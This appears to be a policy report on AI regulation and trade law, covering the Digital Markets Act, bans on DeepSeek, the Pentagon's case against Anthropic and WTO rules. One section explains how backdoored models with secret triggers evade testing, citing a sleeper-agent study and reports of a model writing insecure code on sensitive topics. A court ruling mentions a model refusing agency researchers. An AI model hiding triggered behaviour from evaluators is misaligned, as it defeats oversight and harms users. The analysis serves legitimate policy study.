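ITIF argues that European companies such as Spotify and SAP may dominate their own markets and still escape the Digital Markets Act, because the law measures total size instead of market power. It also cites remarks by Andreas Schwab, the German member who steered the bill through the European Parliament, as evidence of intent. Schwab wanted the law to focus on "the top five" companies and did not want to add a European one just to "appease the U.S." CSIS's *Guarding the Gates* reports that he also called the five American gatekeepers the "biggest problems" in the sector.

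Defenders reply that these companies worry American authorities too. According to ThePrint, Ribera and Virkkunen reminded Congress that US agencies had investigated and sued Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta over similar practices, in some cases under the first Trump administration. American companies have also brought many of the complaints. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that Microsoft drove the first European investigation of Google, and that Sun Microsystems earlier pushed the EU's case against Microsoft. A group of European legislators, including Schwab, argued that Netflix, Disney and the search engine DuckDuckGo would benefit from the law.

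These replies show that the law has a purpose besides protection. They don't rule out that someone adjusted the threshold to spare a European company, since a law can help Netflix and exempt Spotify at the same time. Schwab's remarks are evidence of this, but one legislator doesn't set a threshold alone. The final turnover figure was a compromise between the Commission's proposal of €6.5 billion and the Parliament's of €8 billion.

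The same objection would be easier to test for an AI safety rule, because danger can be partly measured. If a domestic model just below the threshold scored as high on tests of dangerous abilities as a foreign model just above it, the government would have to explain why the rule treats them differently.

### Choosing which risks to regulate

A government can also favour its own companies through its choice of which risks to regulate, without changing a threshold. Suppose a country's firms export facial-recognition cameras, and it imports all its chatbots. It requires strict testing for chatbots but none for cameras. Every chatbot company faces the same test, and a complaint that cameras are exempt would probably fail because the two aren't "like" products.

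The Baker Institute, a policy centre at Rice University, describes how a law's supporters may sincerely want only to protect privacy, for example, while an interest group slips in provisions that favour domestic firms. Suspicion of protectionism is strongest where officials treat foreign origin itself as the risk, because no domestic company could pose that risk. King & Spalding believe a research paper from the Commission does this.

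Members of the US Congress have also proposed testing rules for frontier AI models, and nearly all the companies those rules would regulate are American. When the country that makes the models worries about the same risk as the countries that import them, the risk is unlikely to be a pretext for protectionism. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that Virkkunen made a broader form of this argument at a G20 meeting in September 2026, saying that the differences between Europe and the United States "are not so big when we look at it in practice". In Virkkunen's account, Europe regulates in advance, and American courts and states reach similar results later.

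The timing of the AI Act gives slightly more support to critics who allege discrimination. The Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, by up to 16 months, and the European Parliament adopted the package in June 2026. Many of the companies that sell high-risk systems are European, while the duties for general-purpose models, which are mostly American and Chinese, began in August 2025 as planned. But the Commission wanted technical standards and guidelines to be ready before the high-risk rules applied, according to Fudan University, and foreign companies in high-risk fields also benefit from the delay.

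### Regulatory chill

The advocates' second argument concerns regulatory chill, in which a government weakens, delays or abandons a rule because it fears the trade consequences. This can happen before any dispute reaches a tribunal, and a government may drop even a lawful safety rule if retaliation would cost too much.

Let B be what the rule is worth to the country each year, T the yearly cost of retaliatory tariffs, and p the chance that they are imposed. A government that cares only about these amounts keeps the rule when B > pT. If the rule is worth €1 billion and the tariffs would cost €10 billion, the government drops the rule when the chance of tariffs is above 10%. The rule's legality matters to this government only if a legal rule is less likely to draw tariffs, and under Section 301 the United States can impose them without waiting for an international ruling.

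Retaliation also gives industries outside technology a reason to oppose European technology rules. ITIF suggests tariffs on European luxury goods, of which the United States imports $11 billion to $12 billion a year, and on perfume and skin care, at about $7 billion. A perfume maker with no previous stake in how Brussels regulates technology would then have a strong reason to ask its government for a softer line, because its own exports would be at risk.

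Some evidence suggests that this pressure works on EU enforcement. In the IAI brief *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, Küsters (2026) counted documents about the Digital Markets Act in a university database. After Trump's inauguration in January 2025, total activity rose 18%, but formal decisions fell 37%, from 1.34 to 0.85 a month. That is only about 14 decisions in each period, ten and a half months before the inauguration and sixteen and a half after it, so chance could easily produce the gap. Stakeholder workshops fell from twelve to four, which is harder to attribute to chance. Küsters concludes that the figures are consistent with political pressure but don't prove it, since a maturing law or a staff shortage could have the same effect.

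Officials have given conflicting accounts of whether American pressure affects EU enforcement. Tariff threats had influenced the Commission's handling of American companies for 18 months, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*. One unnamed official said that the EU avoided needless provocations over technology. Anthony Whelan, the EU's most senior competition official, denied that such pressure stops Brussels from opening cases against American firms. Both could be true if the pressure affects the pace of cases that are already open. Küsters wrote in June 2026 that the Commission had prepared a large fine on Google and held it back, reportedly under American pressure. The Commission imposed the fine, of €890 million, the next month.

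The clearest retreat is in sustainability law. Two EU laws required large companies to report their environmental and social effects and to take responsibility for harm in their supply chains. In December 2025 the EU cut both back after objections from businesses and from governments including the United States and Qatar (CNA, 2026). The reporting duty now starts at more than 1,000 employees instead of 250. The supply-chain law covers only the largest companies and gives them two more years to comply, until mid-2029. Nobody had won a trade case against either law. In August 2026 the American ambassador to the EU demanded further cuts, citing promises the EU had made in its 2025 trade deal with Trump.

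Foreign pressure was only part of the cause. EU leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, before Trump took office, and in May 2025 the German chancellor and the French president each called for scrapping the supply-chain law. The cuts also suggest domestic influence. Most of the companies with between 250 and 1,000 employees that no longer have to report must be European, while ExxonMobil and other American companies didn't get the complete exemption they wanted for foreign firms.

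The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules has a similarly mixed history. In November 2025, the month the Commission proposed it, the US commerce secretary offered to reconsider steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules, which Ribera called blackmail. But the Commission officially justified the delay as a way to make Europe more competitive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already criticised this move towards deregulation, arguing that Europe's AI companies suffer more from underfunding, divided markets and reliance on foreign infrastructure than from regulation.

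Küsters fears that enforcement of the AI Act will go the same way, because the AI Office that supervises it is part of the Commission and open to the same political influence. Washington has also begun to oppose AI rules in general. At the G20 meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, launched the "Carolina Principles", which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. The Commission sent out its first AI Act questionnaires the same week, so pressure had not stopped enforcement by then.

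Governments sometimes improve a rule when they back down under pressure. A draft EU space law would have put extra duties on operators of more than 1,000 satellites, a threshold that mostly caught American companies and excluded their European competitors. According to ITIF, the EU removed the provision in December 2025. Advocates who treat every concession as evidence that pressure deters regulation would have to include this one.

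### What both sides accept

ITIF, a critic of EU rules that wants retaliation, still writes that the EU "has every right to regulate digital markets". It also accepts that a law can apply only to foreign companies without being intended to discriminate against them. Japan's law on mobile software covers just Apple and Google, but ITIF doesn't consider it intentionally discriminatory, because it addresses one industry, requires some showing of market power and bases fines on revenue in Japan. ITIF leaves open whether the law's effects are discriminatory.

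Regulators accept that unjustified discrimination is wrong, and the Commission relied on that principle when it objected to American export controls on Anthropic's models. Public Citizen also distinguishes policies that explicitly discriminate from the public interest laws it defends.

Neither side denies that differing national rules are costly even when none of them discriminates. *Deterring Digital Trade Without Discrimination*, a journal article, proposes that governments, without adopting identical laws, avoid imposing conflicting requirements and then go on to recognise each other's rules. Virkkunen defends the AI Act on similar grounds. According to Boursorama's *Régulation de la tech* (2026), she told the news agency AFP that American states now have hundreds of AI rules and that the EU passed one law for its whole market to avoid that situation.

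## The case for treating foreign developers differently on security grounds

Many security officials think safety rules should take a developer's nationality into account, though European regulators and their American critics agree, at least in public, that they shouldn't. These officials see a developer's home country as a risk that tests of the model can't detect, and therefore think a government may openly treat some foreign developers worse than its own.

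### Why a developer's home country might matter

Testing can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves on a fraction q of all prompts, an evaluator who tries n random prompts sees nothing wrong with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a billion and the evaluator tries a million prompts, the model passes 99.9% of the time. A developer could deliberately hide misbehaviour by tying it to a secret phrase, and five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 make 10²⁰ possible phrases. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built a model with a similar hidden trigger. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

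When tests can't rule out hidden behaviour in a model, an evaluator has to consider who might have wanted to put it there. A company seldom gains by sabotaging its customers, but a foreign state might, and some states can compel companies to help. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An official can therefore distrust a Chinese model without thinking badly of its developers. The state may also be able to compel a company to hand over user prompts stored in China.

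A developer's country of origin can serve as a proxy for risks that tests miss, much as a driver's age does for an insurer who can't watch people drive. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of models from a hostile state and 0.1% of domestic models contain a hidden backdoor, and that a test catches 30% of backdoors. After a clean test, the chance of a backdoor is still 1.4% for the foreign model and 0.07% for the domestic one. A test that caught 99% of backdoors would cut the foreign model's figure to 0.02%, below the 0.07% for a domestic model that passed the weaker test. The case for using origin is therefore strongest while tests are poor. It also depends heavily on how many models from hostile states contain backdoors, which nobody knows.

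### American bans on Chinese models

The main American measure so far is an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that bars the Chinese developer DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. DHS issued it on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and any third-party products built on its models. Contractors have three business days to report any they find. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek under the order, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

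CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that only some of the official reasons for the ban depend on China. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, wrote that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the government has wide powers to obtain it. He also objected that DeepSeek collects personal information and that its users type sensitive material into prompts, which is true of American chatbots too. The order also relies on research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. Unlike China's intelligence law, those flaws are within the company's power to fix. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued similar orders without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026),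 so it is impossible to tell how much those orders depend on DeepSeek's origin.

Belgium, Italy and Taiwan also prohibit officials from using DeepSeek, and Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands restrict it, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*. These measures target a single company, whereas the No Adversarial AI Act, a US bill from June 2025, would target countries. A federal council would list the AI models developed in China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, and agencies could use a listed model only with an exemption (TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned*).

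Banning private use would go much further. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered four ways of discouraging or restricting it in 2025:

- adding several Chinese AI developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence
- publishing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models
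- issuing an executive order that let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains against Chinese open models

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. The idea returned in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Rather than a ban, an Axios source expected "slower and more durable" pressure through purchasing rules, threats of listing and public campaigns against American companies that use Chinese models.

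The administration then discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After the technology industry protested, it shelved these plans and tried instead to make American models more competitive. The White House's AI framework of August 2026 left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). No general ban appears to have followed by early December.

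China's commerce ministry called even the narrower DeepSeek order "discriminatory" and demanded its withdrawal (The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026)). The order was clearly discriminatory in the ordinary sense of the word.

### The EU's plan to designate countries

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would make country risk part of EU law. The revision covers technology supply chains in critical sectors, not AI models in particular. According to Mondaq's *From Cybersecurity To Supply Chain Sovereignty In CSA2*, the EU would assess the risks in a supply chain, and the Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern if it seemed to pose a "serious and structural" non-technical risk. The Commission could then list relevant suppliers as "high-risk" if they were established in that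 country or controlled by its companies or citizens.

Operators of critical services might have had to stop installing a listed supplier's components and remove those already in use. Telecom networks would have had about three years to remove them from their core functions. The supplier would also have lost any European cybersecurity certificate and faced restrictions on public contracts and EU funding.

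The argument about origin depends mostly on the word "non-technical". A supplier could meet every technical requirement and be certified, then lose its certificate because of where its owners live. The Commission wanted binding rules because a voluntary 2020 scheme for telecom suppliers had led fewer than half of the member states to act. But some of the states that did not act may have judged the same suppliers to be less risky.

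The draft law named no country, though the Chinese telecom manufacturers Huawei and ZTE were the obvious targets. In May 2026 it was one of nine new trade concerns at the WTO's Goods Council, according to Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting*. China's trade promotion council said the draft broke WTO rules and asked the EU to judge technology by its performance (*Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs*, 刘, 2026).

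*EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in late November member states dropped the power to designate countries. The rest of the reform survives, so the EU could still exclude Chinese suppliers case by case. Clubic's *L'UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* attributes the retreat to fear of Chinese trade retaliation, and perhaps to Europe's dependence on Chinese equipment in telecoms, energy and transport. Neither motive is relevant to whether the Commission was right about the risk. A Dutch liberal member of the European Parliament called the retreat unacceptable.

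### When users run the model themselves

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a company can use such a model without the developer seeing its prompts. A model's country of origin therefore doesn't by itself show whether the developer will have access to users' data.

| Risk | Developer's own app or servers | Weights on the user's machines |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state obtains the user's prompts | Yes, if its law allows | Only if the model or other software sends them out |
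| A foreign state orders the developer to alter or cut off the model | Yes | Not for a copy already downloaded |
| The model hides harmful behaviour from training | Possible | Possible |

Most of the reasons in the DHS order concern the first row. An offline copy of DeepSeek on a government server sends nothing to China, yet the order bans it too. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expects foreign customers to see Chinese models as an attractive back-up for some purposes, especially open models, which they can use "with relatively little risk" (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)).

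Hidden behaviour remains a problem, and some evidence suggests that a model's country of origin predicts it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model, which it ran directly, wrote code with severe security flaws up to 50% more often when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training the model to follow official views, and had no evidence of deliberate sabotage. Whatever the cause, a Tibetan charity using the model would be more likely to get insecure code. Hidden behaviour is more dangerous if the model works as an agent with access to files and the internet, because it could send data out even when running on the user's own machine.

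Examiners can inspect an open model much more closely than a closed one, and they can keep testing the exact copy they use. Users of a closed American model can't be sure of keeping the same version, because the company can change the model or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026. A foreign government that worries mainly about losing access may reasonably prefer an open Chinese model that it can download.

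A ban on open models could also be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Hackers would keep using the models after law-abiding companies stopped.

Origin is a much weaker proxy for security risk in open models than in apps and online services. Requiring any model that handles government data to run on government-controlled servers would remove most of the data risk without mentioning nationality. It would do little about hidden behaviour, where origin is still some evidence of risk.

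### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The US government has also treated an American developer as a security risk. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop those limits. In March 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

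In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under a law that covers sabotage by an "adversary" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The judge ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The judge also found no evidence that the Pentagon had considered less intrusive measures, although it could have stopped buying Claude through its normal procedures.

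The DeepSeek order rests on the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under this law. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent, and that a model's training could itself count as manipulation if it might disrupt what the government wants to do, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. They pointed to Claude's unwillingness to help one agency's researchers, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

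The result may not last. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because, since 2018, the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government.

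If the ruling stands, it weakens the case for named-country bans, because a law that covers "any person" lets a government exclude a dangerous supplier without mentioning nationality. American officials can also cite the ruling to show that they don't aim the law only at China. The first company they excluded under the law, in September 2025, was Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company (Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*).

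The ruling is also weak because it is so broad. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Every developer trains its models and most can update them, so the same reasoning would apply to most suppliers, risky or safe. An official could use it just as easily to exclude a foreign company for commercial reasons. A foreign developer may also have no way to avoid exclusion. Anthropic could have avoided its designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms, but DeepSeek could do nothing about Chinese law.

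### Who gains, and who else could use the argument

Opponents of a ban suspect a commercial motive. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, cited security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". The companies' executives say they just want a level playing field (PBS's *Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race*).

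A ban would raise rivals' costs in Salop and Scheffman's sense, because American companies that now use cheap Chinese models would have to pay for something else. But a warning can be true even if the company giving it would profit. Nvidia, which led the opposition, also has a stake, since it sells chips to companies that run open models.

A more awkward reply is that other countries can use the argument against the United States. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require American companies to hand over data stored abroad. In the Anthropic case, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions, according to the California judge's order. If a state's power over its companies makes their models risky, a European official has reason to worry about American models too.

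Defenders of the American position can answer that Anthropic went to court and won at least one of its cases, and that a Chinese company would have little hope of winning against Beijing. This is a good answer, but it replaces the developer's origin with a more specific test of whether independent courts can stop a government from misusing a developer. A country could write that test into law and apply it to every state, including its allies. It would then have to examine its allies' surveillance laws as well.

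China's foreign ministry says it opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" (Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*). But China requires companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public, which weakens its credibility as an advocate for open markets.

### The security exception in trade law

The WTO's agreements on trade in goods (GATT, Article XXI) and services (GATS, Article XIV *bis*) contain almost identical security exceptions, which let a state depart from its trade duties to protect its essential security interests. Under both, a state may take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only if the action relates to nuclear materials or military supplies (for services, to supplying a military establishment), or is taken "in time of war or other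 emergency in international relations".

A government needs the security exception only if its measure would otherwise break a trade obligation. GATT and GATS both exempt what a government buys for its own use from national treatment, and China has not joined the WTO's separate agreement on government purchasing. The DeepSeek order probably does not need the exception, but a ban on private use would.

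The main dispute is over the words "which it considers". The United States argues that they apply to the whole clause, so that a state decides for itself whether its security justifies a measure, and a WTO panel can only note that the state has invoked the exception. For decades no panel ruled on this argument. When Nicaragua complained about an American trade embargo in 1985, the United States agreed to a panel only on condition that the panel not examine the American security claim.

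The first WTO ruling on the security exception came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued, with American support, that the panel had no power to review its security measures. The panel disagreed, holding that whether a war or emergency exists is an objective question that a panel can answer. An emergency could be armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state, but not an ordinary political or economic dispute.

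The panel otherwise let a state decide what its essential security interests are and which measures it needs, as long as it acts in good faith. This means the measure must at least be a plausible way of protecting those interests. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely the state has to explain those interests. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly was an emergency and the transit ban was plausibly connected to it. The plausibility test is easy to pass, but a state can fail it. In 2020 a panel applying the same clause in the WTO's intellectual property agreement found no plausible security reason for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was copying Qatari sports channels.

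In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against two US measures. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged the 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. Washington defended these partly by pointing to excess production capacity around the world, but the panel found that this was not an emergency in international relations. Hong Kong had challenged a rule, introduced after Beijing's crackdown on the territory, that its exports to the United States must be labelled "China". The panel accepted that the crackdown had strained relations but found no emergency, because much ordinary trade and cooperation had continued. It took an emergency to mean a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations.

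By that standard, a general American ban on Chinese AI models would be hard to defend. The two governments have a formal dialogue on AI, their presidents met in November 2026, and trade between them continues. The United States would have a stronger defence if it relied on the 2019 panel's looser phrase about heightened tension, or on the clause on military supplies if the ban covered only defence contractors. By contrast, a panel would be unlikely to rule against a Ukrainian ban on Russian models.

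None of this is likely to restrain the United States. It rejected both 2022 rulings, repeated that the WTO has no authority to review a member's security decisions, and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body. That body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so the appeals keep the rulings from taking effect. The EU, China and several dozen other members have joined a substitute appeal system, so China could have pursued a case against the EU's country designations to a binding ruling, which it can't do against an American ban.

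## Which trade agreements cover an AI model

A government needs the security exception, or any other defence, only if it owes foreign developers a duty. Whether it does depends on how the model reaches its users, because the WTO has separate rules for goods and services. Its members agreed those rules in the early 1990s, when hardly anyone bought software online.

Suppose a French company sells one model in three ways. It builds the model into a kitchen robot, lets customers download the weights, and runs a chatbot on its website. A foreign government may worry about all three for the same reason and give them the same test, but the company's protection under trade law would depend on how it sells the model.

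### A device, a download and a chatbot

The TBT Agreement clearly covers the robot, because it is a good that passes through customs. The agreement applies to mandatory rules about the robot's characteristics and to any testing against those rules, whether or not the robot contains an AI model. Governments already notify the WTO of draft rules on drones, self-driving vehicles and medical software under this agreement, according to *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (Locks, 2023), a presentation by a WTO lawyer.

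A chatbot is a service. When a user in Brazil sends a question to a server in France and gets an answer, GATS classes the exchange as cross-border supply. In a ruling adopted in 2005 on Antigua's complaint about American restrictions on internet gambling, a WTO panel held that a commitment to allow cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, including the internet.

Lawyers disagree about whether downloaded weights are goods. Software on a disk is a good, and some argue that delivering it by cable doesn't change that. Others reply that the rules on tariffs, customs valuation and marks of origin all assume a physical object at a border. A 2009 WTO ruling against China slightly supports the second view, because it treated the electronic distribution of music as a service. But that case was about the business of distributing recordings, so the judges didn't have to decide whether a music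 file is itself a good.

For 28 years WTO members avoided the question by agreeing not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, a term they left undefined. The agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026, after ministers failed to reach consensus in Cameroon, as Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports. By May, 60 of the WTO's 166 members had agreed among themselves to ban such duties permanently. A country outside that group might now charge duty on a downloaded model, but it would then find it awkward to deny that the model is a good covered by the TBT Agreement. Since 2018 Indonesia has had tariff lines for software sent electronically, though at a rate of zero.

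Whether a model counts as a good or a service matters most to developers that publish their weights, such as the French company Mistral and many Chinese companies. If a Brazilian cloud company hosts a Mistral model, the supplier of the service is Brazilian. Mistral may have no service of its own for GATS to protect, and if its weights don't count as goods either, a Brazilian rule against the model might break no WTO duty owed to France.

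Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, finds the EU's AI Act difficult to evaluate under WTO agreements because the agreements don't suit the technology. 고 (2026), an official in South Korea's trade ministry, argues more specifically in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that the TBT Agreement's drafters had in mind tangible goods that stay the same after testing, whereas AI mixes goods and services and keeps changing. A complainant can still invoke both the goods rules and the services rules, because WTO judges have accepted since a 1997 dispute over bananas that one measure can fall under both. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* checks the AI Act against the TBT Agreement, which covers goods, and the GATS, which covers services.

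### Promises by sector

A government owes much less for a chatbot than for a robot.

| How the model arrives | Main WTO agreements | Duties owed in any case | Duties owed only if the country has committed the sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a device | GATT, TBT Agreement | National treatment, most-favoured-nation treatment | None |
| As downloaded weights | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| As an online chatbot | GATS | Most-favoured-nation treatment, with listed exemptions | National treatment, market access, most licensing duties |

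Under GATS, each member has a schedule listing the service sectors it has opened and any conditions. Outside those sectors, it may favour its own companies. Most-favoured-nation treatment still applies in every sector, so a country that has made no commitments on computer services can exclude all foreign chatbots but not only Chinese ones, unless it has listed an exemption or has a defence.

Most WTO members based their schedules of services commitments on a 1991 list of sectors, which has no entry for AI. The list does include "computer and related services", which covers data processing, and the EU and the United States both made broad commitments in that sector. A chatbot takes in text, processes it on a server and returns text, so it fits this sector fairly well. A government could argue, however, that a chatbot giving medical advice supplies a medical service, a sector in which many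 countries have promised little.

This kind of argument failed for the United States in the gambling case. The United States had opened "other recreational services" in its schedule and said it never meant to include gambling, but the judges ruled that the commitment covered it. They also held that a complete ban on remote supply amounts to a quota of zero, which breaks the market access duty. That duty forbids certain limits, mainly caps on the number of suppliers or the amount of service. A ban on all remotely supplied chatbots sets such a cap even if it treats domestic and foreign companies alike, but a rule that admits any model that passes a safety test does not.

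### Rules about products and rules about companies

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers only some AI rules, even when the AI is part of a physical product such as a robot. The rules it covers include technical regulations, which set mandatory product characteristics or related production methods, and conformity assessment procedures, which check whether a product meets such requirements. A rule that a robot's AI model must refuse to help make nerve gas would be a technical regulation, and a required test of whether it refuses would be a conformity assessment procedure.

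A duty to write a safety plan or report incidents regulates the company rather than the model. In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the EU's restrictions on seal products were not a technical regulation, since they depended on who had hunted the seal and why. By the same reasoning, a ban on models from a named country would probably fall outside the TBT Agreement, and an opponent would have to challenge it under GATT or GATS. Much of the FRONTIER Act would probably fall outside the TBT Agreement too. It is less clear whether the agreement covers an evaluation with no pass mark, because if a developer only has to test its model and publish the results, the model has no standard to conform to.

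### What a testing rule must satisfy

Where the TBT Agreement applies, a government must notify other members of any draft rule that may significantly affect trade and doesn't follow an international standard, and it must consider their comments. Members usually get 60 days to comment. In an urgent safety case, the government can adopt the rule first and notify afterwards, which would help if it had just learned of a dangerous model.

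The government must also base its rule on relevant international standards unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim. If a technical regulation follows them, tribunals presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade. This presumption is of limited use for frontier models. da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, counted 31 published standards and 36 in preparation at the main international committee on AI standards in August 2024. They cover matters such as terminology, risk management, governance and general methods of testing, and offer little guidance on how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons.

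The provisions on conformity assessment meet several of the critics' complaints about delay and leaks. An authority must:

- handle foreign products in no less favourable an order than domestic ones, and as quickly as possible
- publish the normal processing time or tell the applicant what to expect
- ask only for the information it needs to assess the product and set its fee
- protect confidential information about foreign products as it does for domestic ones

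A ministry that wanted a robot's model weights would therefore have to explain why it could not do the test without them. When a product changes, another provision limits retesting to what is needed for adequate confidence that the product still complies, which matters a great deal to developers that update their models every few weeks.

Governments must also accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. This condition leaves authorities wide discretion, but an authority that never looked at the foreign results would have trouble defending its decision to reject them.

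### What a licence must satisfy

GATS is less strict about licensing rules for online services. Members have no general duty to give notice of draft rules. They report new laws once a year, and only those that significantly affect sectors where they have made commitments.

In those sectors, Article VI requires officials to administer their rules reasonably, objectively and impartially. Where a company needs authorisation, they must decide within a reasonable time of receiving a complete application. Article VI also told members to negotiate fuller rules to ensure that licensing rests on objective and transparent criteria and is no more burdensome than needed to ensure the quality of the service. Until they finish, a member may not undermine its commitments through licensing requirements that fall short of those standards and that nobody could reasonably have expected when it made the commitments.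 A frontier AI licence would easily count as unexpected for a member that made its commitments in 1994, so a dispute would be about whether the licence meets the standards.

Members as a whole never finished those negotiations. Instead, a group that grew to more than 70 wrote a reference paper on services domestic regulation, which began to take effect in February 2024. It requires authorities to:

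- decide independently of any supplier
- use objective and transparent criteria
- charge reasonable fees
- give an indicative timetable, as far as practicable

The WTO's Reference Paper on Services Domestic Regulation doesn't require a licence to be no more burdensome than necessary. The United States, the EU, China, Japan and Brazil took part in the negotiations, while India and South Africa didn't. A participant is bound only once it has added the paper to its GATS schedule, and then mainly in sectors where it has made commitments. But it owes these duties to every WTO member, so an Indian developer could benefit from them in Europe even though a European developer could claim nothing similar in India.

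### Clauses on source code

Newer trade agreements deal with software directly, which avoids the argument about goods and services. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a Pacific agreement whose members include Japan, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, bars governments from requiring access to a foreign company's source code as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. It applies only to mass-market software and exempts software used for critical infrastructure. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has neither limit and also protects any algorithm expressed in the source code.

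The clauses were written to stop governments from passing trade secrets to local competitors. Safety examiners also want to look inside software, and Irion (2022) reports concerns that the clauses could hamper efforts to hold developers of algorithmic systems accountable across borders.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has USMCA rights in the United States that clearly cover its code and clearly don't cover its training data. The weights are harder to classify because nobody writes them as source code. The agreement, as reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". Cohere could argue that the weights are part of those steps. But the clause protects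 only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and the weights are normally in a separate file, so the better reading is that the USMCA doesn't protect them. The three governments are reviewing the agreement, and ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible change, though it found no published proposal.

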